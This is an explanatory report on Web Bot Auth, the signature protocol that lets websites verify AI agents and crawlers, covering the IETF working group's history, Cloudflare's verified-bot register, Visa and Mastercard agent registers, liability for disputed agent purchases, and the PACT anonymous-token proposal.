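To produce the signature, the agent puts the listed items into a short text and signs that:

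```
"@method": GET
"@authority": shop.example
"@path": /boots/42
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": [the full list, times, keyid and tag]
```

This text is the message *m* in the signature check. It includes the expiry time and the address of the keys, so changing either invalidates the signature.

### How the shop checks it

When the request arrives, the shop's server, or a company that filters traffic for the shop, takes these steps:

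1. It reads the three headers and rejects the signature if it has expired.
2. It looks for a stored key that came from agent.example and has the right fingerprint. If it has none, it fetches the key directory.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received.
4. It runs the check with the public key, the text and the signature.

The shop can fetch the operator's keys after the first request arrives, so the two need no prior arrangement. If the shop cannot get the key, it should treat the request as unverified rather than treat the signature as invalid. A shop can also refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, but the protocol doesn't require this.

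In step 2, the shop has to match the key to both the fingerprint and the address. Otherwise, a fraudster could publish a key at fraud.example and make one honest request so that the shop stores the key. The fraudster could then sign a second request with the same key but name agent.example in the Signature-Agent header. A shop that searches only by fingerprint would find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the request to agent.example. The operator of agent.example could not notice or prevent this, because the shop would never fetch that operator's directory.

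### Copied signatures and stolen keys

If the boots agent signed only the compulsory items, its signature would not cover the method (the type of request) or the path (the page). Someone who copied the request could then attach the signature to an order at shop.example until the signature expired. The signature in the example covers both, so a copy can be used only to view the same page.

No item in the table covers the body of a request, which is where an order would list the boots and the delivery address. An agent can protect the body by adding a header with a digest of it and signing that header. Meunier and Major leave this optional, which suits crawlers better than it suits agents that buy things. They reason that most automated requests only fetch pages, and that a compulsory digest would force agents to hold each body in memory before sending it.

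They recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before. A site can check this by asking for a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once, but the site then has to remember the values it has seen and share that record among all its servers.

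A stolen private key is more dangerous because the thief can sign new requests. The operator can remove the matching public key from its directory, but sites keep copies of public keys to avoid fetching them for every request, and they will accept the thief's signatures until those copies expire. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day. The draft defines no way to revoke a key, and operators have no way to warn sites sooner. In the telephone system, by contrast, an industry board can revoke a carrier's authority to sign.

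Meunier and Major require sites to keep a stored key unless they successfully fetch a newer directory that omits it. If sites discarded keys whenever a fetch failed, a brief outage at the operator would cancel its keys everywhere. Planned key changes cause less trouble because the operator publishes the new key beside the old one for a while, and sites recognise the operator by its web address rather than by a particular key.

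### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone with a private key belonging to agent.example signed a request to view that page within the stated minute. It can then count, limit, or block requests from agent.example, even if the operator changes hosting companies.

Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, so they do not try to stop an operator with a bad reputation from moving to a new domain. Jonathan Hoyland also warned at a November 2025 meeting that anyone can copy somebody else's public key and publish it under their own domain, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. The September 2026 draft limits the harm by requiring the agent to sign the address of its keys, which prevents a fraudster from attributing the real operator's requests to a different name. The fraudster also cannot sign requests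 with the copied public key.

A valid signature does not identify the user. The headers have no place for a user's identity, and Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to an individual could let sites track that person. A valid signature also does not show permission. In one of their examples, an agent asks another company's remote browser to fetch a page, and both sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

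The signature may not identify the business responsible for the agent. According to Rijo, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs browser traffic with its own key, although Amazon plans separate keys for customers. For now, a shop that receives a false order from such an agent can trace it to Amazon's service but would need Amazon's help to find the customer.

### In use before the IETF had a group

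Cloudflare published its proposal on 15 May 2025, and Meunier filed the first draft with the IETF that month. On 1 July, Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme and opened a private trial of a service that lets websites charge crawlers for each page. Rijo sees a connection between the two, since a site has to identify a crawler before charging it. In August, Cloudflare added a category for agents that act on users' instructions.

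The IETF held an exploratory session in Madrid on 21 July. The IETF (2025) minutes show that the demand came from several kinds of company. Chris Needham of the BBC reported that bots made 23% of the requests to bbc.com and took between 10 million and 100 million pages a day, even though the BBC asked many of them to stay away. The web host Vercel was verifying more than 100 bots using a mixture of methods. Google's crawler team wanted to stop other bots from damaging its crawler's reputation, and OpenAI wanted sites to be able to let its agents in.

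At the end, 120 people agreed that the IETF was the right place for the work, one disagreed, and six had no opinion. When the chairs asked who would help write or review the charter, 84 said yes and 16 said no.

The IETF's steering group invited comments on a draft charter until 12 October and announced the new group in *WG Action* (2025) on 23 October. The group was to submit two specifications for approval by April 2026, one for authentication and one for conveying further information about a bot. A guide to good operating practice was due in August.

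The group missed all three dates. At its meeting in Montréal on 4 November 2025, participants objected that the group was discussing solutions before agreeing on the problem, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that they might have moved too fast and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. The agenda for the group's first interim meeting of 2026 still allotted 50 minutes to use cases (IETF, 2026).

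The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft of the signature protocol on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's record. Until then, Rijo reports, the group had gone about ten months without any documents of its own, although the protocol was already in production. The group has now taken over the text, but the IETF has not approved it as a standard. As of December 2026 the draft is still a work in progress, and the September version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

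DMARC also came into use long before the IETF made it a standard, but its makers had finished the design before they submitted it. Web Bot Auth reached the IETF much earlier in its development, and the design has changed since. Revisions in 2026 changed the operator's identifier from the key to the operator's web address, and added guidance on what a site may conclude from an unsigned request. Existing use still limits what the group can change. For example, some agents still send a simpler form of the Signature-Agent header from an earlier version, and the current draft lets sites accept it.

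### What the charter leaves to others

The group works on a small part of agent identity. *Web bot auth Glossary* (Meunier, June 2025) divides the subject into three parts: identifying the organisation that runs a bot, identifying the account of the user it acts for, and proving a single fact, such as age or location, without revealing an identity. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter covers the first. It applies to agents and crawlers that visit websites meant for people, so it excludes an agent that places an order through a shop's machine interface.

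| What the charter leaves out | Who deals with it |
|---|---|
| Who the user is | The site's own login system and the agent's operator |
| What the bot intends to do | The operator, which can describe its purpose in its own terms |
| Whether an operator deserves trust | Each site, or a filtering company or card network with a register of approved agents |
| Whether an unsigned visitor is a bot | Sites and the companies that sell bot detection |

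The group had good reasons for a narrow charter, since sites disagree about what a good bot is and an engineering body has no obvious authority to settle that. But a shop that knows a request came from agent.example still needs a basis for accepting or refusing it. Most shops won't investigate every operator, so they are likely to rely on the judgement of a company that does.

In Vercel's presentation in Madrid, Casey Gowrie described the company's stance as neutral, saying it would verify bots and customers would decide which ones they wanted. Yet Vercel's bot protection automatically blocked unverified bots. In practice, bots must be verified to enter sites that use it, though the protocol doesn't require this.

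On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to develop standards for agents to prove which user they work for. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that the company plans to take the work to standards bodies but did not name the coalition's members. Cloudflare argues that a site sees only the agent, yet bears the cost when someone disputes an order or abuses an account. It also says sites cannot simply block agents once they make up most traffic, although it gave no figure for their current share.

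In the meantime, Cloudflare's customers can use a "Hashed User ID", a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users. Without it, the shop might ban thousands of customers because one placed false orders. A private company is therefore already supplying a form of user identification that the working group excluded.

Another IETF group, AI Preferences, deals with part of the question of purpose. Flanagan (2026) explains in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that the group is developing ways for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content for purposes such as training. The group does not authenticate crawlers or check whether they comply. A publisher could use both groups' standards and still have to enforce its wishes itself.

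The charter also commits the group to considering the extra burden authentication places on bots and websites, taking care to "avoid architectural bottlenecks", and addressing the effects on the openness of the web. The operational documents, which were to include the guide due in August 2026, are meant to cover openness. The group had adopted no document by then, and the authentication protocol is further advanced than the work on its consequences.

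Public review changed little in the charter and left its exclusions and promises the same. The version in the IETF's *WG Review* (2025) described a way for web servers to "retrieve" more information about a bot. The approved charter uses "convey" instead, which more clearly allows the bot to send the information itself.

### Who signs and who checks

Several of the largest AI companies now sign at least some requests. The entries for OpenAI, Google and Amazon come from Rijo's explainer, and the one for Meta comes from observations by DataDome, which sells bot detection.

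| Operator | What it signs | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT agent | No share of requests given |
| Google | A subset of requests, under the name agent.bot.goog | Google calls the system experimental |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore | A service key, with customers' own keys planned |
| Meta | Some requests from its Muse assistant and its Meta-WebIndexer crawler | Unannounced, and a small share so far |

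In guidance published on 4 May 2026, Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and their DNS names as the main method, and to treat signatures as supplementary. A site that follows this advice would accept a genuine but unsigned request from Google's agent if it came from the right address. Google can recommend this because it has well-known addresses of its own, which a small operator on rented servers may lack.

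The evidence about Meta is weaker. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) describes a post by Jérôme Segura, DataDome's head of threat research, who had seen signed requests since about 12 October. Segura inferred that Meta was testing the protocol but did not say how many requests he had seen. At the end of October, Meta's public instructions for verifying its crawlers still described only IP addresses. The signatures are still useful for Muse because it shops for people from cloud servers and had not previously identified itself to sites.

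On the receiving side, Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Vercel, Shopify and the login company Stytch have added support for the protocol. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on it. DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its customers. In most cases, a company between the agent and the website checks the signatures, so the website's owner may never handle a key.

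Meunier and Major want the IETF design to let sites verify operators they have never dealt with. But an operator must register its key directory with Cloudflare before Cloudflare counts its traffic as verified. An operator can therefore follow the IETF draft exactly and still need Cloudflare's approval.

Partial signing also limits what a site can do about impostors. A fraudster can omit the signature and put an agent's name in the User-Agent header. The site can safely reject that request only if it knows that the real operator signs everything. PayPal and Yahoo faced the same problem with unsigned mail in 2007, and DMARC later let any domain owner publish a policy on mail that failed authentication. The Web Bot Auth draft gives operators no equivalent way to tell sites to reject unsigned requests made in their name. As long as Google and Meta sign only some of their traffic, a missing signature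 is poor evidence of fraud, although having one can help a request get in.

Segura concludes that sites still need fingerprinting, the practice of examining technical details of a visitor's browser to work out what the visitor is. DataDome sells this service and so benefits from the conclusion, but the conclusion does follow from the small number of signed requests. Meunier and Major also tell sites that an unsigned request does not indicate whether its sender is a person, a bot or someone trying to avoid detection.

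### Objections about burden and centralisation

In the minutes, critics object to the proposed remedy but don't dispute that sites have trouble with bots. Some of their objections concern the burden on sites. To check signatures itself, a site has to fetch and store keys and guard against requests that trick it into fetching huge files or contacting addresses inside its own network. Brian Campbell suggested that mutual TLS, in which the client proves its identity while setting up the encrypted connection, would be less burdensome. Meunier and Major chose signatures within the request partly because they work with existing web equipment and remain intact when the request passes through intermediaries.

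Signing requests is cheaper for a bot operator than alternatives such as buying a block of IP addresses. Signing needs only a domain, a key file and some code, while IP addresses are expensive and may come with a previous owner's bad reputation. This is the best argument that the protocol helps newcomers. Any website can check signatures itself, but a small one may find it cheaper to use a filtering company, which can fetch an operator's keys once and use them for thousands of sites. The protocol therefore gives small sites another reason to depend on a large intermediary.

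Mark Nottingham presented the background to the work in Madrid on Cloudflare's behalf, and said one of its aims was to keep authentication from creating a new central choke point. In Montréal, he acknowledged that centralisation was still a risk because bots would build up reputations over time. A new agent has no record of good behaviour, even if it can sign its requests as well as Google can.

Daniel Gillmor put the worry about well-funded companies more bluntly, warning that if sites and hidden bots keep trying to outwit each other anyway, Web Bot Auth could mainly create a fast lane for providers with money. Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to cope and wanted the group to concentrate on well-meaning independent operators with few resources. Cooper also doubted that identity was a good substitute for information about behaviour.

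Gillmor's most persuasive example was a bot run by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, to find out what prices an anonymous shopper sees. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it different prices. Samuel Schlesinger agreed that letting a site block Consumer Reports would be a bad outcome. The danger remains in the September 2026 draft, because it lists providing different content to bots among the uses signatures support.

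Signing is voluntary, and Meunier and Major advise operators who want to remain unidentified to use something else. The Consumer Reports bot could therefore visit unsigned, but only where sites admit unsigned bots, and the draft allows sites to refuse them. In Montréal, Meunier replied that the proposal also aimed to win bots fair access to the web. That seems right for bots that sites already want, but the proposal does less for a bot whose job is to check up on the site.

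John Levine, an editor of the DMARC standard, said the discussion felt very similar to email's trouble with spam. Levine said that email's reputation systems were imperfect but had three decades to develop, and that the group should also study the ideas that failed along the way.

Eric Rescorla questioned the group's aim, arguing that the internet exists for its users and that the group should therefore protect anonymous browsing and ask how to shield sites from heavy traffic, without helping them discriminate between particular bots. Controlling the volume of requests would protect the BBC's servers, but it would not meet the BBC's need to enforce licences with particular AI companies, which requires knowing which company is sending the requests.

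In July 2026, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) proposed an alternative in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* for cases where a site only needs to admit wanted bots and limit their requests. The site could do both without linking each request to a particular sender. That month's IETF (2026) agenda allotted 40 minutes to the anonymous system, the same as to the signature protocol, and 15 minutes to guidance on good crawler behaviour, if time permitted.

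## Registers of approved agents at Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard

Once the shop has verified the signed request for boots, it can rely on a register of approved agents to decide whether to serve the page. A register lists the authenticated agents that the company keeping it has chosen to trust. Cloudflare keeps one for web traffic in general, and Visa and Mastercard keep registers of shopping agents. Anyone can generate a key and start signing requests, but only the company that keeps a register can add an agent to it.

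### Applying to Cloudflare

In August 2025, Cloudflare announced a category called signed agents, which extended its older list of verified bots. Lee explained in *The age of agents* that a crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot does one repetitive job for the company that runs it, whereas an agent's many users each give it different instructions. To qualify, an agent had to take its instructions mainly from end users, its platform had to sign requests with Web Bot Auth, and it had to follow Cloudflare's policy. The first to qualify were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare also included its own remote browser, Browser Rendering.

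Cloudflare has since merged signed agents into the main list. Under its current rules, *Verified bots*, Cloudflare labels each entry "direct" if only the operator can send requests through it, or "intermediary" if a wide range of users can. The boots agent would be labeled "intermediary".

An agent's operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard, so it needs a Cloudflare account even if it runs the agent on another company's servers. On the form, which Cloudflare introduced in August 2026, the operator states what the bot does, how the bot uses the pages it reads, and whether the operator or somebody else decides to send the requests (Laxman, *BotBase for Operators*). The operator of the boots agent would tick "Agent" and, if the agent can pay, "Transact".

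Cloudflare sets two conditions for verified status. First, the bot must identify itself honestly, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses with a stable User-Agent name, or a DNS check on its addresses. Second, it must not abuse its access. It must obey robots.txt, a site's file listing pages that automated visitors should avoid, and keep its request rate "reasonable", which Cloudflare does not define with a number. Cloudflare must also not have seen it evade site owners' preferences or attack sites.

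Applications to Cloudflare's bot directory have grown about sevenfold since 2023, and the company now checks them automatically. It looks for duplicates, checks that the bot's name is distinctive, and tests the claimed method of identification. A bot that passes every check can enter the directory at once, and staff review doubtful cases. All these checks concern identity. A new bot has no record of behaviour, so Cloudflare can judge its conduct only after observing it in operation.

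Operators had told Cloudflare that applying felt like a black box. PPC Land reported that until 28 August 2026, applicants could wait indefinitely and could find out more only by emailing support. An earlier version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* page told rejected applicants to ask support for the reason. The dashboard now shows the reason, and applicants can correct the form and try again.

### The traffic threshold and removal from the list

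Cloudflare's older *Verified Bots Policy* also made it harder for small operators to qualify. It required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, so that it would show up in the traffic sample Cloudflare analysed. An agent with 40 users who each had it open 20 pages a day would make only 800 requests. If sites then blocked it for being unlisted, it would have had trouble attracting the users it needed to qualify.

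Agent Community's blog post *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objected to these thresholds and added that Cloudflare removed bots when their traffic stopped and restored them when it resumed. The current rules set no minimum, which removes the most obvious barrier to newcomers.

Cloudflare can still remove a bot that breaks its conditions. Its examples of violations include traffic that does not match the bot's declared purpose, unpatched security flaws, and an AI crawler that ignores a site's request to wait between visits. Cloudflare also removes a service if an attacker takes over the service's IP addresses, which protects sites but may penalise an honest operator.

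Cloudflare's current rules, unlike the earlier version, let it withdraw verified status from every bot an organisation runs if the organisation repeatedly breaks the policy, or follows it with one bot while breaking it with another. A company could therefore lose access for its shopping agent because of what its crawler did.

### What listed and unlisted agents meet

Until July 2026, Cloudflare's basic bot protection let verified bots through by default. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced that verified status would now only make a bot "allowable", and whether it got in would depend on its category. They also announced new defaults from 15 September 2026.

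| Visitor | Default treatment |
|---|---|
| Unverified bot | Blocked |
| Verified search crawler | Allowed |
| Verified agent or training crawler, at a domain that joins Cloudflare after the change | Blocked on pages that show ads |
| Crawler that combines search with AI training | Blocked wherever the site's owner has chosen to block training |

Lee and Becker reason that an owner who puts ads on a page means for a person to see it. Under these defaults, the verified boots agent could read a new shop's product page if the page had no ads, but not a new magazine's review of the same boots if the review had ads, regardless of how the agent behaved. Site owners can change these settings, even on the free plan.

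The rule for combined crawlers covers those of Google, Apple and Microsoft. Cloudflare wants such companies to run a separate crawler for each purpose, and the rule puts some pressure on them to do so. But a site that blocks Google's crawler risks disappearing from Google's search results, so many site owners have good reason to opt out of the rule.

An agent that doesn't declare itself also has to get past Cloudflare's detection systems. One of them, Precursor, looks for inhuman behaviour, such as unnatural cursor movements, throughout a visit. Lee and Elmore reported in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that it made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 customer domains in 24 hours. They found that many sessions switched from a person to an agent and back, for example when a shopper had an assistant handle the checkout.

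Lee and Elmore also described countermeasures planned for late 2026. A site could respond to suspected bots at random, trap them in an endless maze of AI-generated pages, or give them fake content such as false prices and stock levels. Legitimate shopping agents would wait in a queue instead. Cloudflare designed the fake content for bots that collect data without permission, but a legitimate unlisted agent can look much like one. A user whose agent is blocked at least knows that something went wrong, while a user whose agent is given a false price may buy the wrong boots without ever finding out.

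The rules make it hard to run bots that check up on shops, like the Consumer Reports bot that came up in the IETF discussion. To get listed, such a bot would have to declare itself and obey the robots.txt file of the shop it was checking. If it stayed unlisted, the shop could show it false prices and ruin the comparison.

### How far Cloudflare's list reaches

Lee and Becker say that more than 20% of web domains are behind Cloudflare, and they call losing trusted status there "a deterrent with teeth". The 20% figure comes from Cloudflare itself and counts domains rather than visits. According to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated, and agents are the fastest-growing part of it.

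A fifth of domains may sound like something an agent could do without, but one task often involves several sites. If each site has a one in five chance of using Cloudflare, the chance that a task involving *n* sites will meet at least one of them is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

The chance that at least one site blocks an unlisted agent is 49% for three sites, 67% for five and 89% for ten. The calculation assumes that the sites are chosen at random and use the default settings, which many owners will have changed. Still, an unlisted agent that compares boots at five shops would often have to leave out at least one.

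Edge, a smaller network company that also filters traffic, describes a system that fetches the key directory named in a signed request and uses it to identify the agent. This is how Meunier and Major meant Web Bot Auth to work between parties with no prior relationship. A site using Edge must still decide what an identified agent may do, but the example suggests that Cloudflare could authenticate operators without an application form. Cloudflare needs the form because it also vouches for the conduct of the operators it lists.

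### The user behind a shared agent

A listing for an intermediary covers all its users, including dishonest ones. When Cloudflare detects an attack, its best response is often to block everything from the same source, but blocking an agent platform could shut out honest people "who just want to order pizza".

In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing a partial remedy, in which a platform that sends requests for other companies adds a line naming the company behind each one:

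`Forwarded: for="openai"`

A site that trusts OpenAI could then admit its requests whether they came directly or through someone else's platform. But the site has to rely on the platform to fill in the line honestly. Lee and Becker acknowledge that this kind of trust might not extend beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

Cloudflare made a broader argument in November 2026 in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, a position paper by Bryan Becker about personal agents that run on a company's computers rather than the user's own, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Rijo reports that the paper lists 14 problems for websites and rests on Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle. This holds that the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation".

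A shop can recognise a regular customer who visits in person, and offer them a loyalty discount or refuse their order because of past fraud. Under the principle, it should be able to do the same when the customer sends an agent. The agent and its operator must also be accountable, since an agent can work day and night and do many things at once.

The principle also supports a conclusion that sites may like less, which is that shops should not demand the user's identity from every agent that browses. A person can usually look at boots without giving a name, so this demand would change the relationship and reduce the privacy of people who use agents. The paper sets out a scale of user identity with four levels, and how much privacy users keep will depend on which level sites require for ordinary browsing.

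Cloudflare's immediate answer to the problem of shared agents is the Hashed User ID. A hash turns an identifier, such as a username, into a code. The same identifier always produces the same code, but recovering the identifier from the code is hard. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (October 2026) presented these codes as a way to investigate and block account abuse in general. The November paper applies them to agents, so that a shop can block one account behind Muse and keep serving the others.

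The code identifies an account rather than a person, so it won't necessarily stop someone who opens a second account. It presumably also helps less when an agent checks out as a guest. Because Cloudflare's network generates the codes, the method is a service for Cloudflare's customers, whereas any site can check a Web Bot Auth signature. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) that week announced related controls that let site owners see which personal agents visit and manage their access.

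Cloudflare leaves the longer-term standards to the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, whose members it has not named. The companies behind DMARC also designed it among themselves before taking it to the IETF, but they made their membership public. Without the names, outsiders cannot tell whether the coalition represents agent operators, users and small sites, or mainly companies that sell filtering. Its membership matters because the IETF group's charter excludes authenticating users, so the coalition's proposal may be the first that many sites see.

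### How Visa and Mastercard register agents

A shop that blocks most bots still wants to sell to customers who send agents. On 14 October 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that Visa, Mastercard and American Express would use Web Bot Auth in their programmes for shopping agents. Lohe and Allen explain two of these programmes, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, in *Securing agentic commerce*.

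Under the IETF draft, an operator publishes its public key on its own domain. In the card schemes, the operator registers its agent with Visa or Mastercard, which hosts the key in its own directory. The cryptography is the same in both, but a shop that verifies a request with a key from Visa's directory learns that Visa has approved the agent as well as who signed the request. Each network decides what an agent must do to earn approval, and Lohe and Allen do not describe those requirements.

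Each request must carry a nonce (a single-use value) and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The signature in the sample request is valid for an hour, compared with the minute Cloudflare suggests for ordinary Web Bot Auth. The nonce makes the longer period safer.

A shop could make the checks itself, but Lohe and Allen expect many shops to leave them to Cloudflare. Cloudflare makes the usual checks on the key, the times and the signature. It also confirms that nobody has recently used the same nonce and that the tag is "agent-browser-auth" for browsing or "agent-payer-auth" for paying. The sample request has the general tag "web-bot-auth", so an exact copy would fail the tag check.

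The schemes also let the shop link the agent to a particular consumer and tell the agent how to pay. The shop might accept an ordinary guest checkout, a very small payment, or a network token, which replaces the card number.

Cloudflare planned a ready-made rule that would exempt all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard from a shop's other bot protection. A shop that turned it on would in effect let the card networks decide which agents could enter. This could be sensible for a small shop, since Visa knows more about payments than the shop does. But an operator that wants to sell its agent's services widely may have to satisfy Cloudflare, Visa, Mastercard and American Express separately, even though all four use the same kind of signature. Large operators can handle that work more easily than new ones.

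Actual use of the schemes is harder to establish. Cloudflare announced that agents built with its tools would soon be able to shop at "millions of merchants", but that figure covers merchants the agents might reach, not just those that check signatures. By September 2026 agents were already completing purchases for people, Andrew Shikiar wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, considered it still unresolved how anyone could confirm who was behind an agent's purchase.

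### Who pays for a disputed purchase

Card networks had rules for disputed online purchases long before agents existed. If a cardholder tells their bank that they never authorised a payment, the bank can reverse it through the network, and the shop's bank takes the money back from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence. The shop generally bears the loss from online fraud, but if the cardholder's bank confirmed the buyer's identity during the purchase, for example by asking for approval in a banking app, that bank usually bears it instead.

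An agent makes these disputes more complicated, because the user may have approved some purchase but not the one the agent made.

| The user's complaint | What a valid signature from a registered agent shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I never asked for any boots" | Which agent sent the payment request | Whether the user gave the instruction |
| "I set a limit of €150 and it spent €190" | The same | What limit the user set, and whether the shop could have known |
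| "It ordered size 43 instead of 42" | The same | Whether the user, the agent or the shop made the mistake |

The scheme can link the agent to a cardholder, which helps with the first complaint but does not prove that the cardholder agreed to this purchase. Settling the other two would require a reliable record of the user's instructions. Shikiar argues that agents need cryptographic proof of human authorisation and its limits.

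As Lohe and Allen describe them, the two schemes deal with recognising agents and taking payment, but do not change who bears the loss from a disputed order. Unless the networks adopt special terms for agents, a shop that accepts a registered agent may therefore remain liable if the cardholder successfully disputes the order. The complaint in the November paper that websites pay for disputed agent purchases is consistent with the ordinary rules.

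Who bears the loss when a registered agent misbehaves affects how far a shop should trust a register. If the shop bears it, the network has less reason to be strict about whom it registers. Telephone carriers had the same weak incentive, and some gave their top grade to callers they had barely checked. Card networks do have a reputation to protect, and too many disputes might lead shops to stop accepting agents. If the network or the cardholder's bank had to bear the loss whenever a registered agent paid, they would have a more direct reason to check.

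### Cloudflare as arbiter and seller

In its post, Agent Community supports Web Bot Auth as the right foundation for accountable traffic, but objects that Cloudflare both decides which agents are trustworthy and provides the route for agents that want to be trusted. A carefully chosen list is valuable to the businesses that buy Cloudflare's bot protection, and it draws agent operators to Cloudflare. Agent Community accepts that this is rational for a company and good for its customers, but argues that it puts new and unusual agents at a disadvantage elsewhere on the web.

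Cloudflare has gained more commercial interests in agents since it launched the signed agents category. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) described a service that gives users a permanent web address as an identity. Their agents can show this address to merchants, and the users can choose to stay pseudonymous. Users can also fund a wallet by bank transfer, hold the money in a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and let their agents spend it. Cloudflare explains that merchants can easily offer a free trial to a person but not to an anonymous agent, because one person can run dozens of agents. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a trial service in which AI companies report their use of publishers' content and Cloudflare handles the billing.

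| What Cloudflare provides | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| Bot detection and blocking | Websites |
| The register of verified bots and agents | Websites and agent operators |
| Remote browsers and software for building agents | Agent developers |
| Billing for the use of content | Publishers and AI companies |
| Identities and wallets for agents | People who use agents |

Cloudflare therefore judges agents that compete with those built on its own tools. It also checks signatures for Visa and Mastercard while offering a different way for agents to pay. Search Engine Journal writes that Cloudflare gains more control over the infrastructure for agents through PACT, a newer protocol that several browser makers are helping to develop.

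Cloudflare replies that the system is open and that site owners make the decisions. The signature specification is public. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare publishes its list of trusted bots in a standard format that any server can read, and that other organisations can create their own registers with different criteria. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* presents Web Bot Auth as a way for publishers to "decide who they welcome and who they don't".

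The admission rules support part of this reply. Cloudflare accepts bots that identify themselves by IP address or DNS, so operators do not have to use the protocol it invented. It also plans to honour the Visa and Mastercard registers, which it doesn't control. Anyone can look up the bots it has approved, but a rejection appears only in the applicant's dashboard. Cloudflare also has a commercial reason to be fair, since shops lose sales if it turns away useful agents.

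The evidence on whether Cloudflare favours its own Browser Rendering product is mixed. Lee reported that Cloudflare always gave Browser Rendering a bot score of 1, which marks traffic as automated, and did not consider it eligible as a verified bot in its own right. But Browser Rendering joined the signed agents list on the day the list opened, before most competitors could apply. Cloudflare has a conflict of interest, but Agent Community does not show that Cloudflare has abused it, and names no operator that Cloudflare rejected to favour its own products.

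Site owners only partly decide which agents to admit. They can override Cloudflare's defaults, but many will leave them alone, and Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. The finer controls also cost money. According to Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.signed_agent*, a reference page for writing security rules, only customers with an Enterprise plan and its Bot Management service can use the setting that singles out signed agents. A small shop has simpler switches for search, agents and training, so it depends more on Cloudflare's judgement of which agents belong on the list.

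Also, even if another organisation starts a rival register, the operators on it gain nothing at a Cloudflare site unless the site's owner or Cloudflare chooses to honour it. If Cloudflare were only one option among many, losing its approval would not be the deterrent that Lee and Becker say it is.

The reply is weakest on the conditions themselves, because Cloudflare can set the terms for using the signature specification even if the specification is fully open. In July 2026 Cloudflare started testing a new line for robots.txt that indicates how much of a page a bot may keep: nothing, enough to quote and link to, or all of it. It added the middle setting for customers who already let it manage that file. Bots that disregard these signals will lose verified status, and bots that reproduce pages in full cannot have it. Many publishers will welcome these terms, but the terms regulate what a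 bot does with content rather than its identity. The IETF's AI Preferences group is still working on its own way for publishers to express such preferences.

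## Anonymous tokens from browsers and websites

An agent's operator must identify itself to join the registers that Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard keep. A site could instead admit visitors who prove they are in good standing without revealing who they are. On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it would develop such a system with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the e-commerce company Shopify. The partners call it Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) and want both people and agents to use it.

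The browsers involved, Chrome, Edge and Firefox, together hold about 77% of the market, according to StatCounter figures in Collins's *Keeping the internet authentic* (2026). Most people could therefore get PACT through a browser update. Apple, which makes Safari, is not a partner.

Mozilla's *PACT*, a technical account from June 2026, explains why sites want a new test. Privacy-protecting browsers hide many of the details sites once used to recognise bots, and bots now solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop them, faster and more reliably than people do. Some sites respond by demanding a login or blocking anyone who uses a VPN, a service that hides the user's IP address. These sites also block personal agents because they cannot tell the agents from abusive bots.

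The share of web traffic that comes from bots is disputed. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* repeats Cloudflare's figure that automated systems make 58% of requests for web content. An internet measurement researcher's blog, rud.is, relays the objection that this figure covers only HTML pages, and that about two thirds of all traffic on the same Cloudflare dashboard still comes from people. Agents were the smallest category of bot on that dashboard. Bots can still cause a site serious trouble when they are a minority of its visitors.

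### Google's Web Environment Integrity

An earlier Google proposal, Web Environment Integrity, would have let a site ask an attester to vouch for a visitor's browser, operating system and hardware. The attester would have used identifiers and protected code built into the device to determine which ones the visitor was using.

If someone visited the boot shop with a new browser on an old laptop, the attester might not approve the laptop, or the shop might accept only browsers on its own list. Mozilla objects that users would have lost control at both points, and that such lists would have made it virtually impossible to build a new browser. In a shorter post, *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, Mozilla adds that the scheme would have let a few hardware and operating system vendors decide who could use the web.

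Critics made similar arguments on the proposal's public GitHub pages in 2023, and Google abandoned the proposal that year. According to rud.is, the team behind Chrome's open-source code shelved it after the discussion there had covered its dangers thoroughly.

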